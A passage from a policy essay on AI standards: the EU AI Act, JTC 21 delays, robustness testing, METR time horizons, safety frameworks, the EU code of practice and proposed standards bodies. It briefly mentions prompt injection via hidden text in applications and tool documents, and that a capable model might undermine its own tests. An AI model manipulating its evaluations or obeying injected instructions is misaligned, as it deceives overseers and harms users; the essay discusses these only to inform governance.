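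Interim deliverables could have helped with the AI Act. JTC 21 could have published the parts of a standard that everyone accepted, such as what a provider has to record, and continued to argue about the rest. Providers could then have started working from the published parts in 2025. But companies might build their products around the interim text and then resist any change to it. If the interim text had left out the test for gaps in work history, the equality body would have to persuade the committee to impose a new cost on companies that believed they already complied.

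Clearer deadlines are less promising. JTC 21 had two clear deadlines and missed both. A deadline can make members compromise if they dislike what will happen when they miss it, such as the Commission writing common specifications itself. But the Commission didn't write any in 2025, so the next late committee may expect it to wait again.

The proposal would also place stronger obligations on standards bodies to include small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities, while expecting the bodies to finish in two-thirds of the time. These aims can conflict, because more participants usually means more comments and more disagreement, unless the participants have the time and money to follow the work from the beginning. Small businesses have a different complaint. In a statement in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), their association SMEunited warns that the proposal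 risks reducing their role to supporting EU legislation, when they also need standards to compete.

Even if the Commission's estimate is right, an average of four years is longer than EN 18286 took and more than twice as long as the Commission first gave JTC 21.

### Paying people to write

More funding could shorten drafting without removing any votes. The EU already pays some experts to take part through its StandICT.eu project, which the European Commission says has provided over €7 million to more than 900 experts across all of information technology, or about €8,000 each. That helps people attend meetings, but it doesn't pay for many months of full-time writing.

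If the EU had hired two full-time drafters for each of the ten AI subjects, at €100,000 a year per drafter, two years of their work would have cost €4 million. That is about as much as the EU gives in one year to the four organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment. Between meetings, the drafters could have prepared texts, sorted comments and written up the competing options, and the committee would still have made the decisions.

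Hired drafters could not have made the members agree, and whoever hired them would have gained influence over the first draft. They would probably save the most time on subjects where people know what they want to say but are too busy to write it down. Where researchers have not yet worked out a reliable test, such as how to measure a language model's robustness, more drafters would mostly produce more drafts without bringing a standard much closer.

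## Is advanced AI stable and measurable enough to standardise?

More drafters can help only once there is a test to write down. The toy standard EN 71-3 has what a testable standard needs: a defined property (the chemicals a toy releases), a method that any competent laboratory can repeat, and a pass mark, which in this case comes from the law. Two laboratories testing the same toy should reach the same verdict. Bisconti and Galisai argue that AI weakens this assumption. Advanced AI makes all three requirements harder to meet.

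### What does "robust" mean?

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, a technical report that CEN and CENELEC have adopted, describes robustness as a system's ability to maintain its performance under any circumstances. No laboratory can test a system under every circumstance, so somebody has to choose which ones to test.

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) divides robustness into two parts. "Robustness of what" is the aspect of performance that has to stay stable. A filter for children's videos should let almost nothing harmful through, even if it blocks some harmless videos, while a shop may accept false alarms from a system that catches most thieves. "Robustness to what" is the kind of change the system has to withstand. For the recruitment software in the earlier examples, this could be typing errors, an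 unusual layout, applicants from a country missing from the training data, or hidden text that an applicant has inserted to manipulate the result. Software that handles typing errors perfectly might still give the wrong result when an application contains hidden text.

The choice of test matters even between very similar products. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In one, researchers tested a network that looked for kidney cancer in tissue slides. They used six methods of subtly altering an image to cause a mistake, each at three strengths. In the other, researchers trained a network to find signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on American X-rays to see whether it still worked on a different population. Both studies measured how well the network separated sick patients from healthy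 ones, using the same score before and after the change. But the kidney test would provide almost no evidence of whether a network works in another country.

The ISO/IEC series on robustness had not settled these choices when Tamponi and colleagues reviewed it in 2025. The first part gives an overview of methods, the second covers mathematical proofs, and a planned third part was expected to cover deliberate attacks and changes in the data. The series dealt almost entirely with neural networks, did not distinguish between their designs or uses, and mostly did not cover general-purpose models.

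Risk managers normally start by writing down what a product is for and how people might foreseeably misuse it, but nobody knows in advance all the circumstances in which a general-purpose model will be used. Ziosi and colleagues found that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature for frontier models, whose abilities depend on the prompt, the tools connected to them and the products built on top of them. Most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

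Roberts and Ziosi describe a similar problem with bias. Researchers have well-tested remedies for software that does one job, such as sorting CVs. They can rebalance the training data, adjust the training or correct the results afterwards, and tailor each remedy to the known task and data. A language model is much larger, its developer updates it often, and thousands of products may depend on it in ways that the developer never sees. Those products inherit any bias in the model. Some of the model's relevant properties may show up only after release, when people use it in a particular setting.

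### Can two laboratories get the same result?

A language model can answer the same question differently each time. A laboratory can remove most of this variation by fixing the random seed, the hardware and the software versions, but Bisconti and Galisai point out that the test results often won't match how the system behaves in real use.

Random variation on its own is manageable. Suppose a standard allows harmful answers to at most 1.5% of test questions, and a model's true rate is 1%. A laboratory that asks 200 questions will see more than three harmful answers, and wrongly fail the model, about 14% of the time. If it asks 2,000, it will do so only about 1% of the time. Larger tests cost more, but the method is familiar from opinion polling.

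Sensitivity to test conditions is a worse problem, because asking more questions doesn't reduce it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measured this sensitivity when it changed the software that runs its tests. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports METR's results for five models that attempted the same tasks with the old and new programs. The length of task that a model can complete, which is METR's measure of ability, fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes for GPT-4o but rose from 122 to 164 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The margins of error were wide, but GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old program, probably because of how it prompted them and gave them tools. On a larger set of tasks, three models got nearly the same results with either program, so careful laboratories can sometimes agree. But METR ran all of these tests itself, and independent laboratories with their own prompts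 and tools would probably differ more.

Test conditions can also make a dangerous model look harmless. Ziosi and colleagues note that testers may give a model fewer attempts, less computing time or poorer tools than its later users will have. A capable model might also undermine the test's accuracy. A toy, by contrast, releases the same amount of lead in a laboratory as it does elsewhere.

When a developer updates a model, earlier test results apply to a version that customers no longer use. Agents can change even without an update, because they may store memories and adjust to feedback. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that its provider cannot trace. More thorough testing before sale would not solve this problem.

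### Where does the pass mark go?

The pass mark for robustness is how much performance may drop when conditions change. Suppose a network correctly identifies 95% of tuberculosis cases in Shenzhen and 88% in the United States. That drop could be acceptable if a doctor reads every X-ray, but not if the hospital sends home everyone the network clears. The network and the test are the same either way, so the limit must depend on how the hospital uses the result.

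Frontier developers use capability thresholds, but Ziosi and colleagues found little guidance on how to combine a test result with the other factors that determine risk. A committee could therefore set a precise pass mark for a test without knowing what level of risk that mark represents.

### How far AI moves while a committee writes

Even a good test may be out of date by the time the standard appears. METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon, gives a rough idea of how far out of date. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of a large set of tasks, usually by paying skilled people to do them. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is one half,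 so a model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

In January 2026, METR estimated that the longest horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a margin of error from 107 to 161 days. If a measure doubles every *d* days and a standard takes *T* days, then the models that exist at publication are 2^(*T*/*d*) times as far along on that measure as those the committee started with. For an 18-month project, *T* is about 548 days, which is 4.2 doublings of 131 days, or a factor of 18. ISO's limit of 36 months gives twice as many doublings, which squares the factor:

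| Doubling time | After 18 months | After 36 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | 7 times | 48 times |
| 161 days (slow end of the margin) | 11 times | 110 times |
| **131 days (trend since 2023)** | **18 times** | **330 times** |
| 107 days (fast end of the margin) | 35 times | 1,200 times |
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | 70 times | 5,000 times |

The 36-month figures vary a hundredfold depending on the trend, so 330 in particular deserves little weight, but past measurements support a figure of about that size. METR puts the horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026. That is a 200-fold increase in just under three years. The margin of error for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the increase could be anywhere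 from about 90-fold to 1,100-fold. A committee that started a standard when GPT-4 came out and took the full 36 months would have published it in March 2026.

If this committee had used a set of half-hour programming tasks to identify unusually capable models, GPT-4 would have failed most of the tasks. By the time the standard came out, the leading models would have passed nearly all of them, so the test would no longer have shown which models needed extra care.

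### What the time horizon does and doesn't measure

The horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do any two hours of office work, because METR's tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times are those of skilled people who are new to the project.

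"18 times" also doesn't mean 18 times more capable, let alone 18 times more dangerous. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues more broadly that no measure of AI ability has equal steps like those of the Celsius scale.

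The calculation uses only the doubling time, which seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated it in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and it changed by less than 10% in every version. The time horizons of individual models were much less certain, and a plausible systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

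The most serious objection is that tidy tasks make progress look faster than it is in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's time horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

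The table therefore probably exaggerates the mismatch for standards on things like how well an AI assistant supports hospital staff. It is a better guide for standards on cyberattacks or automated programming, where success is easy to check and progress has been fastest. Those are also among the abilities that worry governments most.

### Tests that wore out

Several well-known tests have lost much of their value in less time than a standard takes to develop. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, in August 2024. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI declared 18 months later that the test had lost its value. Some of its problems had ended up in the models' training data, and many of the checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

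METR's own tests became outdated even faster. In January 2026, METR increased its number of long tasks from 14 to 31. By 8 May, it warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because too few tasks were hard enough for the best models. In November, it introduced much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of the report on that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR could replace its tasks within the year because no national bodies had to vote on them.

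Even specialists have a poor record of forecasting AI progress, which makes it hard for a committee to write a test for the models it expects at publication. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March already thought this much too low. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes on tasks it completes without first writing out its reasoning. An earlier forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. GPT-6 Astra has nearly exhausted that set of tasks too.

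SWE-bench also illustrates a problem that faster drafting wouldn't solve. Anyone can buy a published standard, so test questions in it can end up in training data, even unintentionally. A model may then pass because it has seen the answers. A standard that has to last for years would do better to specify how to write fresh questions, how many to use and how to keep them secret.

### Which parts of a standard last?

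Benchmarks, capability thresholds, and lists of threats and safeguards date quickly. JTC 21's draft on cybersecurity is a recent example. Security researchers have published detailed catalogues of attacks on AI agents, but according to Nannini and colleagues, these came too late for the drafting, and the working documents of January 2026 did not reflect them. Many safeguards are also new. An engineer who specifies a pressure valve can look up how often such valves fail, but Ziosi and colleagues found very little evidence of that kind for AI.

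General duties and definitions have held up better. The AI Act never uses the word "agent", but its definition of an AI system easily covers agents because it includes machines with "varying levels of autonomy" that can influence their surroundings. JTC 21's draft on risk management requires providers to consider how autonomous a system is and how it adapts, which will still make sense if agents become far more capable.

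Documentation requirements should also outlast individual models. Bisconti and Galisai want logs to record a system's inputs and outputs, the model version and any outside tools the system used. If an agent sends rejection letters to the wrong applicants, investigators will need this information whatever model the agent runs on. Incident reporting may even become more useful as models change, because it can reveal failures nobody thought to test for. Existing incident databases rely mostly on voluntary reports and probably overrepresent cases that made the news, so a standard specifying what to report and when would be an improvement.

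Definitions of roles are moderately stable. Large developers are often both producers and providers as ISO/IEC 42001 uses those terms, and a customer that retrains a model on its own data becomes partly a producer. A committee would have to revise these categories occasionally, but not every few months.

These longer-lasting parts are close to what Roberts and Ziosi call "trailing-edge" problems, which they think standards bodies should concentrate on. But none of these parts shows whether a model is safe. A company could keep perfect logs of a model that helps people make weapons. The logs would help investigators afterwards, but somebody would still need an up-to-date test to stop the release.

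### Stable measurements instead of identical outputs

Bisconti and Galisai accept most of these difficulties but still think standards can include useful tests. Their main proposal is to redefine reproducibility so that a standard would require "stability of measured properties under controlled variation" rather than identical outputs.

For the recruitment software, a laboratory would fix the version and the random seed, then run 1,000 test applications. Suppose the software accepted 80% of the qualified applicants. The laboratory would then repeat the test with reworded applications, different layouts and other hardware. The measurement would be stable if the figure stayed between 78% and 82%, but if a new layout reduced it to 60%, the software would have a robustness problem that the first test had missed. A second laboratory would need to get a similar range, but not the same decision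 on every applicant. To help laboratories reproduce the test, the provider could supply a packaged copy of the test environment, and each laboratory would report how much its results varied.

The same approach could deal with updates. The provider would decide in advance which changes it can monitor automatically and which require a new evaluation, for example because they alter the product's purpose or expected performance. That would take less work than repeating every test after every update, though a provider would be tempted to label as many changes as possible "minor".

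Bisconti and Galisai want the pass marks set in a separate document for each sector, which they call a **sector profile**. A profile for medical triage might set the minimum share of sick patients that a system must identify, and require its confidence estimates to be accurate for different groups of patients. A profile for railways could use the same tests with different limits. If a limit turned out to be wrong, the sector's experts could revise it without reopening the general standard.

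Tamponi and colleagues want similar layers and an online repository maintained by the European standards bodies. The repository would list recommended tests for each kind of product, and providers could propose new methods and report how well existing ones worked. This would shorten the wait for better tests. But providers get the presumption of conformity only by following a text that the Commission has cited. A provider that used a newer method from the repository might therefore have less legal protection, even if it had better evidence that its product was safe.

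The layers also mean more documents. JTC 21 has not yet finished its general standards on nine of the ten subjects in the Commission's request. If each of the ten needed profiles for only five sectors, there would be 50 more documents to write, often with help from the same specialists. Starting with a few sectors where AI mistakes are most harmful, such as medicine, would be more realistic.

Controlled variation works best when a product has a known purpose and ordinary users. A laboratory can, for example, list the layouts in which people submit CVs. With a general-purpose model, the worry is a user who deliberately looks for a variation the laboratory didn't try. A model could refuse 10,000 different prompts asking for help planning an attack and comply with the next one. Bisconti and Galisai recommend independent teams of attackers and regularly updated collections of threats, but concede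 that turning such tests into requirements precise enough for formal assessment is "inherently difficult".

### What remains unsolved for frontier models

Ziosi and colleagues list open problems in frontier risk management and sort them by cause. Some of these problems arise because developers don't apply methods that experts agree on, such as considering how people will use a model as well as what it can do. A standard could help with these problems fairly soon, because it would mainly have to require a known good practice.

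Established methods also don't fit advanced AI. In a hazard and operability study, a common technique in the chemical industry, engineers go through a plant's design and ask at each point what would happen if there were no flow, or more or less than intended. This works because the designers intended a particular flow. Most of what a language model does has no comparable design to deviate from. The technique also works poorly for accidents that are caused by interactions between many systems or that have no precedent.

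The hardest problems are those on which researchers disagree. They include how to keep capability tests valid and repeatable as models improve, how to infer real-world harm from test results, and how to judge whether a safeguard works when nobody has used it for long. Ziosi and colleagues deliberately propose no solutions. A committee could still agree on a text about these problems, but this would not make the tests more reliable.

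A standard could, however, require developers to report exactly how they ran each test, including the model version, prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing time. Ziosi and colleagues found that public reports on safety tests often lack such detail. With this information, another laboratory could at least try to repeat a result, and researchers could find out which of these conditions make results differ.

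## Who else writes rules for advanced AI, and should standards bodies leave it to them?

ISO's catalogue offers little help to a company that wants to test a new model for dangerous abilities. The company can instead use documents from other developers, industry consortia, government institutes and the European Union, some of which took less than a year to write. Standards bodies can compete with these organisations, imitate them or build on what they produce.

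### The rival rule-writers

**Developers** wrote some of the first detailed rules. In a frontier safety framework, a company says which abilities would make its models too dangerous to release without extra protection, and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic published an early one in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to have one. In May 2025, although no standard required it, Anthropic added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. But a company can also rewrite its own policy. OpenAI's April 2025 version let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as one might expect when each company fears its competitors won't comply.

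Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the **Frontier Model Forum** in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It publishes guidance based on its members' experience, such as a 2024 brief on what a safety framework should contain. Manheim, Martin and colleagues call the forum laudable in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), but worry that it could let industry keep control of the content of standards.

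**MLCommons** builds benchmarks. Its AILuminate test, from December 2024, gives a chatbot thousands of prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm, and grades it from "poor" to "excellent". MLCommons keeps 12,000 of the prompts secret so that developers can't train a model on them. Most of the grades compare the chatbot with a pair of reference models. A "good" chatbot gives about as many bad answers as they do, so how safe it is depends on how safe they are.

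**AI safety institutes** test models for governments. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the British, American and Japanese institutes worked mainly on research, standards and cooperation, and had no regulatory powers. Their budgets were very unequal, as the British institute had about £100 million until 2030 and the American one had $10 million for 2024/2025. The British institute's best-known product is Inspect, a free program for running model tests. The American institute belongs to **NIST**, which published a profile of generative AI in July 2024, nine months after the president ordered it. The profile covers 12 risks and suggests about 200 actions to manage them.

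### What safety frameworks and standards can learn from each other

Developers' frameworks and international standards both tell a company how to manage risk, but they have different gaps. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with standards such as ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, and ISO/IEC 23894, its counterpart for AI:

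| Step | Developers' frameworks | Risk management standards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assigning responsibility | Name an officer or committee | Hold top management accountable, separate it from oversight and require enough resources |
| Setting limits | Thresholds for dangerous abilities, mostly in words | Criteria based on severity and likelihood |
| Finding risks | Mostly a fixed list, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks | A broad search, including the limits of what the company knows |
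| Analysing risks | Model tests, sometimes with early signs that trigger deeper ones | Several methods, leading to an estimate of the risk |
| Deciding | Definite consequences, such as withholding the model | A wider range of options and a record of the decision |
| Reducing risks | Safeguards made for AI, such as misuse filters and staged release | A plan, a check that it worked and a judgment about the remaining risk |

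The frameworks are more useful than the general standards to an engineer who has to test a model soon. Meta's, for example, linked levels of risk to three outcomes: stop development, do not release, or release. Google's called for testing models with the extra tools that later users might give them. Several frameworks also provided for incident reports and outside testing, which the general standards rarely cover.

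The standards are better at exposing a weak argument. In OpenAI's framework, a risk counted only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. A danger that nobody yet knows how to measure would fall outside that definition, whereas under ISO 31000 a company should consider the limits of its knowledge. Anthropic modelled its safety levels loosely on American rules for handling dangerous biological materials, which was one of the clearest explanations of a threshold that Ziosi and colleagues found. But they still couldn't tell whether a level in one area, such as biological weapons, represented as much risk as the same level in another.

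Rules for advanced AI could borrow a requirement from ISO 14971, a medical-device standard. A manufacturer may reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only after systematically evaluating how the differences could affect safety. Some AI developers also rely on comparisons with earlier models, but they do not explain publicly whether they evaluate the differences in this way.

The comparison covers published policies, so a company may do more or less in private than its framework describes. It still suggests a standard that a committee could write without inventing new tests. The standard would require developers to explain their thresholds, connect them to the severity and likelihood of harm, and state what they don't know, but it wouldn't set the thresholds.

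### The EU code of practice

The EU has already combined some of these elements in its code of practice for general-purpose models. The AI Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, before any harmonised standard could have been ready, so the Act provided for a code that developers could follow in the meantime.

Drafting started on 30 September 2024 with about 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments. Independent experts chaired the working groups and published three drafts, which they revised in response to comments. The final code came out on 10 July 2025, two months past the Act's deadline but a little over nine months after drafting started. By comparison, EN 18286 took 41 months to go from the Commission's request to legal effect.

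The chairs could work this fast because they controlled the text. Participants could comment but not vote, and no country could hold up a draft by objecting. Influence was still uneven because the developers also had their own workshops with the chairs.

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models, who have to write a safety framework. One of its commitments resembles the standards' rules on responsibility. As the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains, a developer has to decide who owns each risk, who supports and monitors the work, who oversees it and who provides assurance that it is effective. These people also need enough staff,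 money, information and computing power. The Commission published its study on how to interpret this commitment 15 months after the code came out, which suggests that a quickly written text can need a lot of explanation later.

The code also leaves the hardest question of value mostly to the developer, which defines and justifies the level of risk it considers acceptable.

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. The Commission later listed 21 signatories, including Anthropic, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was among the first signatories and that xAI criticized the rest of the code for "overreach". Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act (quoted in TechRepublic's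 *Europe's New AI Rulebook*).

Signing the code brings practical advantages, though it gives no presumption of conformity. The Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, so a signatory has less to prove than a company that uses its own method. Signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Voluntary safety standards usually lack such private rewards, and these probably explain why nearly all the large Western developers signed at least part of the code.

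It's too early to say whether the code has made models safer. The Commission's AI Office could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In an open letter, three policy organisations complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They ask the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing power and test results.

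### How the rule-writers compare

| | Why companies follow it | Who takes part | Who makes the value choices | Time to write |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standards bodies | Customers, contracts and, in the EU, a presumption of conformity | National bodies, with experts mostly from industry | Members by consensus, or the company that uses the standard | Often three years or more |
| Developers' frameworks | Reputation, and now some laws | The company's staff and experts it invites | The company | Months |
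| Frontier Model Forum | Members' shared interest | Six large developers | The members | Months |
| MLCommons | A score to show customers | Companies and academics | The groups that choose the hazards and grades | About a year for AILuminate |
| Safety institutes and NIST | Reputation, and some laws that mention NIST | Officials, with public comments | Officials, or the company | Nine months for NIST's profile |
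| EU code | An easier way to comply with the law | About 1,000 participants and independent chairs | The chairs, and the company for acceptable risk | Nine months |

The faster bodies mostly save time by asking fewer people to agree. None of them has a convincing way to decide how much risk is acceptable, so standards bodies wouldn't solve that problem by handing them the work. The EU code does best on adoption because it is backed by a law.

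### Choosing the most convenient rules

When several bodies write rules on the same subject, a company can pick the ones that suit it, a practice called forum shopping. Suppose three safety documents cost a company 6, 3 and 1 to follow, and its customers pay it 2 extra for following any "recognised" framework. The company picks the cheapest and gains 1. The organisations that wrote the other two now have a reason to make them less demanding, because a document that nobody follows brings them little money or influence.

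The number of documents makes this easier. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, cite a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects. They want different countries' rules to overlap on purpose, partly so that multinational companies can't shop around. (Google's charitable arm funded their report.)

A law can limit forum shopping by setting a minimum that applies whichever document a company chooses to follow. When xAI declined two chapters of the EU code, it still had to meet the Act's duties on transparency and copyright in some other way. Meta has to do the same for all its duties. Outside the EU, a company that ignores the Frontier Model Forum's guidance and cites its own framework is often accountable to nobody.

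### How the Internet's protocols beat ISO's

Newer organisations have pushed ISO aside before. In 1977, ISO began work on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of protocols that would let any computer exchange data with any other. Governments and telephone companies backed the project. Meanwhile, researchers funded by the US Defense Department had developed a simpler pair of protocols, TCP and IP. Their network, the ARPANET, switched to TCP/IP on 1 January 1983, a year before ISO published the reference model that its own protocols would follow.

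The IETF, which began meeting in 1986, took over the development of the Internet's protocols. It let anyone take part and gave its documents away. To make sure a protocol worked, it came to require at least two independently built versions that could communicate before the protocol reached the later stages of approval. Universities could get TCP/IP with Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system. By the time many OSI products were on sale, the Internet was already worth joining.

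OSI failed despite official support. From 1990, the US government required its agencies to buy OSI products for new networks, but it dropped the requirement five years later. In 1992, when the Internet's leaders suggested basing the next version of IP on an OSI protocol, the IETF's engineers revolted. David Clark, one of the Internet's architects, summed up their preferred method as "rough consensus and running code". Some work from the OSI project survives, including the certificate format that secure websites use.

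AI standards could succeed in the same way if the Internet's success came only from open membership and quick, practical work. Roberts and Ziosi doubt this, because the Internet's protocols were interconnection standards that companies wanted anyway. Computers that didn't support TCP/IP couldn't join the network, whereas a developer that ignores a safety test can still sell its model.

"Running code" is also harder to produce for safety. Engineers can see within minutes whether two computers exchange data, but if a developer follows a safety framework and no disaster happens, nobody can tell whether the framework prevented one.

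The IETF has had trouble with externality standards too. Since 1998, it has advised network operators to block outgoing traffic with forged addresses, which attackers use to overwhelm other people's computers. An operator that follows the advice pays for the filter, while other networks get most of the protection. Many networks still don't follow the advice, even though it is technically sound and free to read. This suggests an IETF for AI safety could write good rules quickly but would need outside help to get companies to adopt them.

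### Do protocols for AI agents fit the Internet pattern?

The connections between AI agents and outside tools now look much more like the Internet. An agent needs to use other companies' databases, calendars and payment systems, and connecting each agent to each tool separately is expensive. With 20 agents and 50 tools, developers might have to build 1,000 connections. With a common protocol, they would need only 70, one for each agent and one for each tool.

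In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI models to outside tools and data. OpenAI and Google, its direct competitors, announced support within about five months. Google released Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents, in April 2025. Both protocols later moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. MCP went through four versions in just over a year, less time than a typical ISO project takes to reach its enquiry draft. No regulator had to push these companies, because each gained from being compatible with the others.

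Roberts and Ziosi's finding that advanced AI needs few interconnection standards is becoming outdated for agents. Their distinction between the two kinds of standard still holds, even within a single protocol. MCP's first version had no standard way for a remote tool to check whether an agent had permission to use it, and developers adopted the protocol anyway. An attacker can also hide instructions in a document that a tool passes to an agent. The tool's developer pays for any protection against this, but the agent's user may suffer the loss.

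Protocols could still help with safety, because companies have to follow them to stay connected. If a widely used protocol required every agent to identify itself and its operator, a developer that omitted this information would lose access to the tools that use it. Protocols wouldn't address dangers that arise without a connection, such as a model explaining to its user how to make a weapon.

### A new standards body for AI safety

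While the EU AI Act was still a proposal, O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung suggested looking into a standards body dedicated to the safety of AI with very large effects on society. It would publish its standards for free and start or update them very quickly. It would also state how much each standard reduces the worst risks, which ordinary standards bodies rarely attempt. To gain credibility, it would seek accreditation from ANSI, the American national standards body.

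Accreditation would bring back some of the delay. ANSI requires open participation, a balance of interests, consensus and a right of appeal, and a body that meets these conditions has to answer objections much as ISO does. O'Keefe and colleagues share the worry that such procedures could distract from safety work or delay it. They also expect that a new body would take several years to build.

A commenter on their proposal, who had written an earlier report on AI standards, liked the idea of a dedicated body but thought that standards have difficulty influencing "the vanguard". Standards normally spread good practice from the leading companies to everyone else. A frontier safety body would have to change how the leaders themselves behave, and a new organisation would have little power to do that without a law behind it. It would also give companies one more body to choose from.

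### Reforming the existing bodies

Standards bodies could use their shorter procedures more often or redesign the longer ones. Roberts and Ziosi think this would weaken the careful consensus that gives ISO and IEC their reputation and still leave standards bodies slower than consortia and safety institutes.

They favour smaller changes that make it easier to take part. Standards bodies already offer courses for newcomers, but the experts they interviewed rarely mentioned these as useful, so workshops for particular groups might work better. Academics could receive credit, similar to a citation, for contributing to a standard, which would help because universities don't usually reward committee work. These changes would cost little and could improve any AI standard, but they wouldn't do much for a test that has to change every few months.

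### Routing the work through AI safety institutes

Safety institutes have technical staff and public funding, so they might write standards without depending on sales or on companies' volunteers. In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Kristina Fort describes three ways to organise this and rates them on speed of response, legitimacy and expertise:

| Who works together | Response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable subject |
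| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Institutes of the Seoul Declaration's signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The same group, or only the US, with China | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| SC 42, with institutes advising national bodies | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for understanding how models work |

The first group consists of ten countries and the EU, most of them rich and friendly with one another. They could agree quickly, but Fort thinks other countries, especially China, might reject the results. The problem is worse for catastrophic risk thresholds, which affect people everywhere, because the method Fort considers best for setting them gives most of the world no say. The group could later submit its text to SC 42 for other countries to vote on, but the document would already be finished.

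The plan also depends on what governments want. Most institutes would need new mandates and more staff. The American institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, which suggests an interest in standards. But according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the EU's technology commissioner acknowledged in October 2026 that Washington opposed international regulation of AI. That makes the first two arrangements unlikely for now. The third is the easiest to start, because an institute can advise its national standards body, or offer it an expert, without a new treaty.

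### Audit standards boards

Manheim and colleagues think that writing more fixed audit standards for AI is harmful, because companies would face many inconsistent documents that soon go out of date. They want a permanent board to keep revising the methods that auditors use. Auditors would sit on the board, regulators and industry would cooperate with it, and people at risk of harm would have a say.

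In their plan, an audit establishes facts and leaves the requirements to lawmakers. A financial audit that finds a company owes more than it owns has still succeeded. An AI auditor would likewise report what a model can do, what data went into it and which tests the developer ran. The auditor would also examine the company's management and safety culture, and report serious failures even if the developer had corrected them before release. Otherwise, a developer could use the audit to find and fix problems without the public ever learning that the developer's own checks had missed them.

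This division suits AI fairly well, since a board can agree on how to measure a danger without agreeing on how much of it to accept. But the history of accounting shows how much it matters who controls the board. Before 2002, the American accounting profession wrote its own audit standards. After the energy company Enron hid large debts and its auditor approved the accounts, Congress created a public board that writes audit standards for listed companies and can inspect and punish their auditors. An AI board without such powers could publish excellent methods that auditors ignore to please their clients. Manheim and colleagues concede that a board would not by itself stop industry from capturing the rules, though they expect that working openly would make a lack of progress easier to see.

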